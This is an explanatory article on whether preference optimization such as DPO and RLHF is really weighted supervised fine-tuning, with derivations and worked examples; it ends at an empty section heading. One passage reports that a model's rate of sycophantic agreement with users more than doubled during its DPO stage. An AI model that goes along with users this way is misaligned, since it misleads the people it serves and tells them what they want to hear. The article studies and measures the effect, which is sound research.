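# Is preference optimization just weighted supervised learning?

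## What are the two kinds of training, and what would it mean for them to be the same?

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, to predict each next piece of text from what came before. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions poorly, so they train it further to shape how it answers, a phase called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simpler part of that phase, developers collect good answers to sample requests and train the model to make those answers more probable. Preference optimization uses two answers to each request, a chosen one that some judge preferred and a rejected one, and trains the model to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

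Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, illustrate the difference with a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. An SFT example contains the request and one courteous reply, with an apology and a new deadline. A preference example adds a curt reply, to the effect that the student was busy and professors have to put up with it. Some researchers hold that this second reply adds less than it seems to, and that preference optimization amounts to imitating good answers, with some answers weighted more than others. Whether they are right depends on what "amounts to" means, and defining that takes some mathematics.

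### Policies, losses and comparisons

Write $x$ for the request, or prompt, and $y$ for an answer. A language model builds its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along the answer gives $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of the answer as a whole. Researchers call the model, seen as a probability distribution over whole answers, a policy, a word they took from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. The log-likelihood of an answer is $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The SFT loss is the average log-likelihood of the good answers in a dataset $D$, with the sign flipped:

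$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Lowering this loss raises the probability of the answers in the dataset. The formula includes no bad answers, so they lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "wins" and "loses"). To get from such pairs to numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

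$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every answer's score for a prompt doesn't change these chances, which is what makes DPO possible.

The model has a known weakness when judges disagree. Zeng and colleagues give a case with three raters and three answers. Each rater has a consistent ranking, but when the developers pool the votes, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. This matters more for values than for arithmetic, since people who disagree about values are not making random errors around one shared ranking.

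One more tool is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Forward KL averages over the answers of the target (or of the data), so it is large when the policy neglects something the target often produces. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers, so it is large when the policy often produces something the target rarely would. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, gives a short proof that SFT minimizes forward KL from the data to the policy: the divergence equals the SFT loss minus the entropy of the data, and training cannot change the data's entropy. (The labels wander in the literature, and some authors call the second of these "forward" too.)

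### From a reward to the DPO loss

The older recipe for preference optimization is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to the preference pairs, using Bradley-Terry, and then train the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as SFT left it. Leaving out the prompt to keep the notation light, the objective is

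$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

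This problem has an exact solution. First write the KL term out, so that both terms sit in one average over the policy's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the bracket becomes $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}$. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that everything sums to one:

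$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the bracket equals $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)} - \log Z$, so the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z$. Because $Z$ does not depend on the policy, the objective is, up to a constant, the reverse KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$, which Lambert calls the "reward-tilted reference". This divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

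As a small example of the tilt, suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, A to D. The reference model usually produces A and rarely produces D, which is a much better answer. Take $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Ideal probability | log(ideal / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.146 | −1.232 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.238 | −0.232 |
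| C | 0.15 | 2 | 1.108 | 0.323 | 0.768 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 0.293 | 1.768 |

The fourth column sums to $Z \approx 3.428$, and dividing by it gives the ideal policy. D has the highest reward, but C ends up slightly more probable because the reference model gave C three times D's probability, and D's extra unit of reward contributes a factor of only 2.72. A policy that always answered D would receive a reward of 3 and a penalty of almost exactly 3, for a net score of about 0.004, compared with 0.75 for the unchanged reference model and 1.23 for the ideal policy. With a weaker penalty, at $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal probability of D rises to about 0.65.

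With four answers anyone can compute $Z$. A real prompt has more possible answers than anyone could list, so RLHF never computes $\pi^*$ directly. It samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy, over and over. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

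The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt and share the same $Z$, so the awkward term cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

What remains is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and to ask for the policy under which the recorded preferences are most likely. That is the DPO loss:

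$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward, the score that the policy's probabilities imply. The last column of the table lists it for the ideal policy. D has 1.768 and A has −1.232, so the gap between them is 3, the same as the gap in true reward. Each value is below the true reward by $\log Z = 1.232$, a constant offset that doesn't affect the gap. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on any pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. At the ideal policy, the loss on the pair "D beats A" is 0.049.

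DPO's loss contains no reward model, and training needs no new answers from the policy. This simplicity made DPO popular. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

### Imitation with a filter

Supervised training can also use judgments, in an older and cruder way. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, have a judge score them, discard the poor ones and run ordinary SFT on the rest. This is usually called rejection sampling or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A plainer name is filtered cloning, since "behaviour cloning" is the standard term for imitation in robotics. Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning.

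A small change to the filter can affect which prompts the model trains on, as well as which answers. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Keeping the best answer per prompt represents every prompt once. Keeping the five best answers overall yields two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best answer was mediocre.

These filters can be quite specific. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to report on the weather, keeps an attempt only if an automatic checker gives the answer full credit, the model called the required tool at least once, and the final answer is in a valid format. It then keeps at most two of these attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors, then fewer turns, then shorter text. About 32% of attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters earned full credit and used the required tool, compared with 55% for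 a model with 27 billion.

Filters can also target behavior. For the Korean model HyperCLOVA X THINK, the developers used a language model to score the non-reasoning examples for helpfulness and safety, then dropped those with low scores (*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report*, 2025).

Filtering gives each answer a weight of either one or zero. Reward-weighted regression refines this by multiplying each answer's log-likelihood by a number that grows with its reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that ordinary SFT is the special case where every reward is +1.

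### Three things "the same" could mean

The modest version of the claim is that the updates have the same form. Training changes a model by following a gradient, the direction in which its parameters should move. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes the gradient of every method it surveys as the gradient of a log-likelihood times a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is 1. For filtered cloning it is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty it is the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference. For DPO it is positive on the chosen answer and negative on the rejected one. This description is correct and useful for comparing algorithms, but it does little to settle whether the two kinds of training are the same, because it allows negative coefficients and doesn't specify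 where the answers come from.

A stronger version is that both kinds of training would arrive at the same policy given unlimited data and perfect optimization. The strongest version is that real models, after a finite run on a finite dataset, answer the same way whichever method the developers used.

The four answers show how two kinds of training can use the same form of update and still end at different policies. Suppose a judge accepts C and D and rejects A and B. Filtered cloning on a large sample from the reference model then converges to C with probability 0.75 and D with 0.25, the proportions in which the reference model produces them. Every update is a plain log-likelihood gradient with weight one or zero, but the result is far from the ideal policy, which gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293. The measured gap depends on the direction of the KL divergence.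 The reverse KL from the clone to the ideal policy is a modest 0.59, but the forward KL is infinite because the clone never produces A or B, which the ideal policy produces more than a third of the time.

The two kinds of training can also reach the same policy through quite different updates. Ordinary SFT on a huge dataset of answers drawn from $\pi^*$ would recover $\pi^*$, with every coefficient equal to 1 and no rejected answers. Reinforcement learning from the reference model would also reach $\pi^*$, but its coefficients for the four answers would start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and all end at 1.232, at which point the updates cancel on average and the policy stops moving. However, the SFT dataset requires samples from $\pi^*$, and anyone who can draw those has already solved the problem.

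Two methods with the same ideal solution can still produce different models in practice. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, optimization is exact and the model can represent the best policies. The paper also notes that RLHF-style training on fresh answers has repeatedly outperformed DPO on a fixed dataset in academic, industrial and open-source comparisons. Both methods are preference optimization, so this result doesn't bear directly on SFT, but it does show that proving two methods have the same solution is weak evidence about what a real training run will produce.

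Part of the problem is the last step of the DPO derivation, which replaces $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$. By construction, $\pi^*$ gives zero probability to any answer that the reference model never writes, but the DPO loss doesn't impose that constraint on $\pi_\theta$. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case in which the reference model splits evenly between two answers and never gives a third, and the data contain one comparison, which the first answer wins. RLHF puts all the probability on the winner. The DPO loss is just as low if the policy gives a large share to the third answer, about which the data contain no information. Arguments from end points are also limited because the derivation divides by $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for training agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped that penalty, so $\pi^*$ is not the target in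 those runs.

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest published case for sameness. It derives the SFT loss from a general objective for matching an expert's behaviour, and concludes that SFT learns an implicit reward just as DPO does and is a special case of the same process. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because any policy has an implicit reward relative to the reference model, given by the log-ratio of their probabilities. The important question is which reward the policy has. In the four-answer example, the filtered clone's implicit reward ranks C and D exactly equal (both at $\log 5 \approx 1.61$) and A and B infinitely far below. The judge's filter erased the difference between C and D and the difference between A and B, both of which the ideal policy preserves.

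The real test of the behaviour claim is to compare trained models directly, and the DPO paper already did this. Rafailov and colleagues took a summarization model that had been through SFT and trained copies of it in different ways on the same preference data. GPT-4, as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time. SFT on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve on the starting model. This was a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and a chosen summary is only the better of two, so the chosen summaries may have contained little worth imitating, but their comparison with the rejected ones still gave DPO something to learn from.

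Newer evidence is more mixed. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports an ablation on a pipeline that runs filtered cloning first and DPO second. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 31.0% to 42.8% with both stages, but only to 37.1% without filtered cloning, although the number of preference pairs was nearly the same. So DPO did not make filtered cloning redundant at that size. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the full pipeline raised the score only from 79.0% to 79.6%, which left little gain to compare, so the small 0.8-point drop from skipping filtered cloning is not evidence that the two recipes are equivalent at scale.

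### Why this matters for teaching values

If all three versions of the claim held, developers could teach a model values just by curating its training data. To make a model honest, they would gather honest answers, filter out the doubtful ones, perhaps count the best ones double, and run SFT. They would not need to collect dishonest answers to train against. Their work would also be easier to check, because anyone could read the dataset and see what the model was learning to imitate.

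If the behaviour claim fails, reading the chosen answers is not enough to tell what a model will learn, because training on pairs can instil behaviour that the chosen answers don't display on their own. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a worrying example in OLMo 3, an open model whose post-training runs from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement, or how often it goes along with what a user has said, more than doubled in the DPO stage and stayed high afterwards. In many of the pairs used in that stage, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Training on those pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that GPT had judged.

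OLMo 3 became more sycophantic between two stages of its training, though nobody intended it to. This doesn't prove that the rejected answers were responsible, because the chosen answers in the DPO stage were also new to the model. Separating their effects would require training one copy of the model on the chosen answers alone and another on the full pairs, then measuring sycophancy in both.

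## How can reinforcement learning be done by imitating the best-scoring answers?

The idea that a system can earn more reward by imitating its own better attempts is older than language models. In 1989, Geoffrey Hinton described a simple learning rule, the relative payoff procedure, that was not based on gradient ascent. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, explained why it worked by relating it to expectation-maximization (EM), a method statisticians had used since 1977 to fit models with hidden quantities. They showed that, in some circumstances, every update raises the mean reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. Ordinary gradient steps are guaranteed to do this only when they are small.

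In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) built on this to control robot arms. They judged gradient methods too slow for a robot that learns in real time, and random search too likely to produce movements unsuitable for a physical arm. After about two hours of training, a simulated three-joint arm learned motor commands almost identical to the analytically optimal ones. A simulated seven-joint arm followed its target path almost as well after about six hours, though its commands were further from the optimum.

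### Reweighting, then fitting

The same procedure works for a language model. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced a batch of answers, and suppose every answer has a reward $r(y)$ that is zero or more. The aim is a policy $\pi$ with a high expected reward, $J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. For any distribution $q$ over answers,

$$\log J(\pi) = \log \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)\,r(y)}{q(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)\,r(y)}{q(y)}$$

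The inequality is Jensen's: the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. EM raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps. The E-step keeps the policy at $\mu$ and picks the $q$ that makes the two sides equal, which is $q(y) = \mu(y)\,r(y)/J(\mu)$. The M-step keeps this $q$ and picks the policy that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. Only $\log \pi(y)$ depends on the policy, so the M-step comes down to

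$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(y)\log \pi(y)\big]$$

This is the SFT objective with each answer's log-likelihood multiplied by its reward. The expected reward can't fall, because the right-hand side equals $\log J(\mu)$ before the M-step, the M-step can't lower it, and $\log J$ of the new policy is at least as large as its new value.

If the policy can represent any distribution, the M-step returns $q$. Each answer's new probability is then its old probability times its reward, divided by the mean reward. In the running example, answers A, B, C and D have reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. One round changes their probabilities to 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which raises the mean reward from 0.75 to 1.8.

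When rewards are learned from preferences, weighting by the raw reward makes the result depend on an arbitrary constant, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes rewards only up to an additive constant. For example, adding 1 to all four rewards in the same round gives 0.286, 0.343, 0.257 and 0.114, for a mean reward of only 1.2 on the original scale. Weighting by $e^{r}$ removes the problem, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels.

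Peters and Schaal used exponential weights for a different reason. The derivation needs positive rewards, but theirs could be arbitrarily negative. They let the algorithm adjust how sharply the weights fall as reward decreases during training, which made it converge four times faster in a one-dimensional test. They also required that transforming the rewards leave the best policy unchanged, and assumed that any strictly increasing, positive transformation with a finite integral would do so. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) shows that this assumption is false.

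Weighting answers by the exponential of their score can fail when scores are noisy. Suppose a judge always gives one answer a 2, and gives another a 0 or a 3 with equal chance. The first answer has the higher mean reward, 2 against 1.5. But its mean weight is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, while the second's is about 10.5, so training favours the second.

### Exponential weights and the ideal policy

If we sample answers from the reference model and weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$, the exact fit is the ideal policy $\pi^*$ that RLHF and DPO both aim at. With $\beta = 1$, one exact round on the four answers therefore reproduces the ideal probabilities in the earlier table. This means supervised training with only positive weights and no rejected answers can have the same end point as preference optimization. However, it needs the rewards themselves, while DPO needs only comparisons.

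*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives this update from a constrained optimization problem, which is to find the policy with the greatest expected improvement over $\mu$, subject to a cap on its KL divergence from $\mu$. The solution, $\pi^*$, is $\mu$ tilted by an exponential. A neural network can't be set to $\pi^*$ directly, so the method fits the network by minimizing the forward KL divergence, from $\pi^*$ to the network, which again gives the weighted SFT objective. RLHF minimizes the reverse KL instead, so a network that can't represent $\pi^*$ exactly will approximate it differently under the two methods.

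Their weights also differ from the original ones in using the advantage, which is an action's return minus the average return from the same situation. Within one prompt, this subtracts the same constant from every return, so the answers' relative weights don't change. But it does change how much each prompt counts. If every answer to an easy prompt scores about 5 and every answer to a hard prompt about 0, then without the subtraction the easy prompt's answers count about 148 times as much, although they contain no information about which answers are better. Peng and colleagues report a large improvement from this change on simulated control tasks. They also reuse answers from earlier rounds, and cap the weights so that a few huge ones don't destabilize training. However, the cap can reduce a high-scoring answer's share of the fitted policy. In the running example, D's weight is $e^3 \approx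 20$, and capping it at 10 cuts D's share from 0.293 to 0.171.

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, introduced a closely related method a year earlier. It keeps the two EM steps, but the developer sets a KL limit for the reweighting, and the algorithm computes the temperature (the counterpart of $\beta$) from that limit. On the four answers, a limit of 0.53 would yield $\beta = 1$. The supervised step also has a KL limit, to stop the network overfitting its sample.

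### The lower bound behind filtered cloning

Most developers use filtered cloning instead of graded weights. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, made the case that this, too, is reinforcement learning: SFT on curated data maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, set out the derivation step by step. It starts by writing the expected reward of $\pi$ as an average over answers from $\mu$, with an importance weight to correct for the difference:

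$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,r(y)\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Putting the importance weight in the place of $u$ gives

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(y)\log\pi(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(y)\,(1-\log\mu(y))\big]$$

The first term is reward-weighted log-likelihood, and the second doesn't depend on $\pi$. With rewards of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the others, maximizing the first term is filtered cloning. Zhu and colleagues drop the second term when they state the result, but without it the bound is trivially true, since an expected reward can't be negative here and a log-likelihood can't be positive.

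The derivation requires non-negative rewards, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. It also requires $\mu$ to give some probability to every answer that $\pi$ can give, or the importance-weighted average omits part of $J(\pi)$. With non-negative rewards, the bound still holds without this coverage, but training can't account for any reward the policy might earn outside the data.

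Suppose, as before, that a judge accepts C and D. The reference model produces an accepted answer 20% of the time, and at that starting point the acceptance rate and the bound are both 0.2. A policy that makes C and D each twice as likely has an acceptance rate of 0.4 and a bound of about 0.34. The finished clone makes each of them five times as likely, so its acceptance rate is 1, but the bound is $0.2 \times (1 + \log 5) \approx 0.52$. The gap grows because each importance weight $u$ moves away from 1 as the policy moves away from the data, and $1 + \log u$ falls further below $u$.

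Part of this slack comes from the choice of inequality. The older EM bound leads to the same training objective, and it is exact for the finished clone because it loosens only when the policy raises the probability of some accepted answers by a larger factor than others. A policy that gives C 0.25 and D 0.75, the reverse of the clone's proportions, also has an acceptance rate of 1, but its EM bound is 0.58. For a policy that always answers D, the EM bound is zero. Both bounds are therefore lower for a policy that abandons any accepted answer, however good the ones it keeps. When D really is better than C, the policy should not be penalized for dropping C, and the remedy is to draw new answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes the same limit. Training without negative examples encourages the policy to stay near its data, which restricts how far it can improve before developers must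 sample again.

Qin and Springenberg's own remedy is to add importance weights to the SFT loss, which tightens the bound.

### How far one round can move a policy

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) replaces the bound with an exact result. It shows that a policy that perfectly fits the successful attempts maximizes the first-order gain in success rate, subject to a limit on the chi-squared divergence from the old policy. That divergence is the variance of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so it penalizes putting much more probability on answers that used to be rare. The limit depends on how much the success rate varies from one answer to another, so the developer doesn't set it.

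For a single choice among answers, the relative gain in success rate, the chi-squared divergence and the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates are equal. In the running example, the rewards divided by three can serve as probabilities of success, so A never succeeds, B succeeds a third of the time, C two-thirds of the time and D always. One round raises the overall success rate from 0.25 to 0.6, a relative gain of 1.4, and the other two quantities are also 1.4. An exact round therefore can't make the policy worse, and a round that barely changes the policy has barely improved it. Developers can check how much the policy has changed without collecting new answers.

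One round of filtered cloning can improve a policy very little. In Russo's example, a policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round shifts the probabilities of choosing them to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005% and closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. A round can also multiply an answer's probability by at most one over the acceptance rate, which limits how much more common a rare answer can become. If a model admits a mistake in one answer out of a thousand, and the judge accepts a fifth of all its answers, imitating the accepted ones can raise the share that admit a mistake to at most one in two hundred.

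Russo also works out how filtered cloning relates to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which raises the log-likelihood of each new answer in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the first gradient step of filtered cloning is exactly the REINFORCE step divided by the success rate. A developer who draws new answers after every step is running REINFORCE. One who takes a thousand steps on the same accepted answers is fitting a fixed target, and only the first of those steps is a policy gradient for the current model. (Practical versions of REINFORCE often subtract a baseline, which gives poor answers negative weights. Filtered cloning has none.)

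All this assumes a perfect fit. For language models, Russo can bound how much an imperfect fit changes the success rate, because the text so far fully determines the model's situation. If the loss over a whole answer is within 0.02 of its minimum, the success rate is within 0.1 of the ideal clone's.

### Best-of-n as a target

Another way to select answers is to sample $n$ for each prompt, keep the one with the highest score and train on these winners. This trains the model toward the best-of-n policy, which is the distribution of winners. If $F(y)$ is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than $y$, the chance that all $n$ samples score no higher is $F(y)^n$. The probability that $y$ wins is $F(y)^n$ minus the same power for the answer that scores just below it. For $n = 2$, A wins only if both samples are A, which has probability 0.25, and D wins if at least one sample is D, which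 has probability $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$.

Here are the targets side by side, assuming an exact fit. The KL divergence is the one in the RLHF objective.

| Target policy | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Weights $r$, one round | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 1.80 | 0.78 |
| Weights $e^r$, one round | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
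| Weights $e^r$, two rounds | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| Keep rewards of 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 2.25 | 1.61 |
| Best of 2 | 0.250 | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.098 | 1.21 | 0.14 |
| Best of 4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

The filter is the least efficient of these methods. It moves the policy about as far from the reference model as two rounds of exponential weights do, but its reward is 2.25 rather than 2.55, because it removes A and B without making D more likely relative to C. At $\beta = 1$, its reward minus its KL penalty is 0.64, which is worse than the reference model's 0.75. Best-of-n is much more efficient. Best of 2 has a KL of 0.14 and a reward of 1.21, and no policy with that KL could get more than about 1.25.

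Best-of-n also depends only on how the judge ranks the answers, so the winners would be the same whether D had a reward of 3 or 300. This makes it a good choice when the judge's ranking is more trustworthy than the size of its rewards, but less useful when it matters how much better one answer is than another.

A high threshold can also do harm when outcomes are noisy. Russo simulates a choice among 100 actions. Ninety-nine have a mean reward of 0.5 but usually score near 0 or 1, and one reliably scores around 0.9. A moderately high threshold picks out the reliable action and works better than weighting by the reward itself. As the threshold rises further, lucky results from the other 99 actions fill the accepted set, until a round of imitation lowers the mean reward.

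### What happens when the rounds repeat

The two rounds of exponential weights in the table end at the ideal policy for $\beta = 0.5$. In general, $k$ rounds at $\beta = 1$ end at the ideal policy for $\beta = 1/k$, because each round reweights the policy from the previous one. The original reference model has less influence with each round, and in the limit the policy always answers D. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) contrasts the best policy under reward-weighted regression, which puts all its probability on a top-scoring answer, with a target built from exponentiated rewards, which gives every answer some probability. A developer who wants $\pi^*$ for a particular $\beta$ therefore has to stop after the right number of rounds or keep the original reference model in the loss.

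Štrupl and colleagues proved that repeated rounds converge to the best policy when rewards are positive and the policy can represent any distribution. Brun and Sun (2026) show in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a single choice, the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best success rate grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, though the constant becomes very large when the two best options are nearly equal. For the four answers with the success rates above, their formula guarantees a success rate within 0.01 of the best after 19 rounds, and direct calculation shows that 12 are enough. For Russo's two near-identical actions, the policy takes 230 rounds to reach the point where it picks the better one 99% of the time.

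Under their theorem, the rounds converge to the best policy among those that use only actions the starting policy already takes. If the reference model never gave answer D, no number of rounds would produce it. In practice, a neural network gives almost every text some tiny probability, but developers draw a finite number of samples, and an answer that never turns up in them is not imitated, just as if its probability were zero.

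### From STaR to current training recipes

Language-model researchers have used these methods under many names. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner (2022), fine-tuned a model on its own written reasoning when it led to the right answer. RAFT and ReST, both from 2023, scored answers with a reward model. RAFT kept the top-ranked answers from each batch, while ReST fine-tuned several times on the same batch, raising the score threshold each time, before sampling again. Best-of-n distillation trains a model to give in one attempt the answer that would have scored highest among $n$. Russo places the rejection-sampling stages of the Llama models and DeepSeek-R1 in the same family.

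*Agent Q* (2024), which trained web-browsing agents, uses these methods mostly as a baseline. It notes that their loss has no explicit penalty for drifting from the reference model, so only the number of training rounds limits the drift. It also reports that they tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text, especially on reasoning, and that its own results largely agree. This is evidence against the behaviour claim, even though repeated imitation in theory leads to the same result as reinforcement learning.

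Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 often begin with filtered cloning and then use reinforcement learning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search for and synthesize information, describes SFT as a common "cold start" before online reinforcement learning and distinguishes two sources of training data. In iterative self-evolution, a model trains repeatedly on data it has produced itself, which is the setting of the EM guarantee. In strong-to-weak distillation, a more capable model writes the successful attempts, so $\mu$ is the teacher and the student's target is the teacher's accepted answers. The student is then no longer guaranteed to improve on its own policy, but it is also not limited to answers it already gives.

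*CUA-Master* (2026) describes a recipe for training agents that operate a computer. Each round adds newly verified attempts to the pool from all earlier rounds. The developers then fine-tune the original base model on the whole pool, to avoid the drift that comes from training one copy repeatedly. Pooling old and new attempts resembles the way Peng and colleagues reuse earlier data, and it means that each new round shifts the target less as the pool grows. After these rounds, the developers switch to reinforcement learning "to break through the capability plateau". The reward still comes from automatic checks of whether the task succeeded, but the model now learns from attempts it has only just made.

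## Is the DPO update a weighted supervised update?

Filtered cloning and reward-weighted regression give every answer a weight of zero or more. DPO also trains on rejected answers, and differentiating its loss gives the weight on each one. Let the margin $m$ be the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so that the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The slope of this function is $-\sigma(-m)$. Training never changes the reference model, so its probabilities drop out of the gradient, and a step moves the parameters in the direction

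$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big], \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)$$

Each gradient in the bracket is the one SFT would use for that answer. A DPO step is therefore an SFT step on the chosen answer with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, plus a reversed SFT step on the rejected answer with the same weight. So the update has the form of weighted SFT if weights can be negative.

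A DPO update matches a weighted supervised update for one step at a time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split DPO into a positive and a negative log-likelihood loss. To make the gradients agree, they treat the weight on these losses as a constant while differentiating, although it depends on the model. A developer could run DPO with ordinary SFT code, but would have to recompute the loss weights after every step.

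### How the weight changes during training

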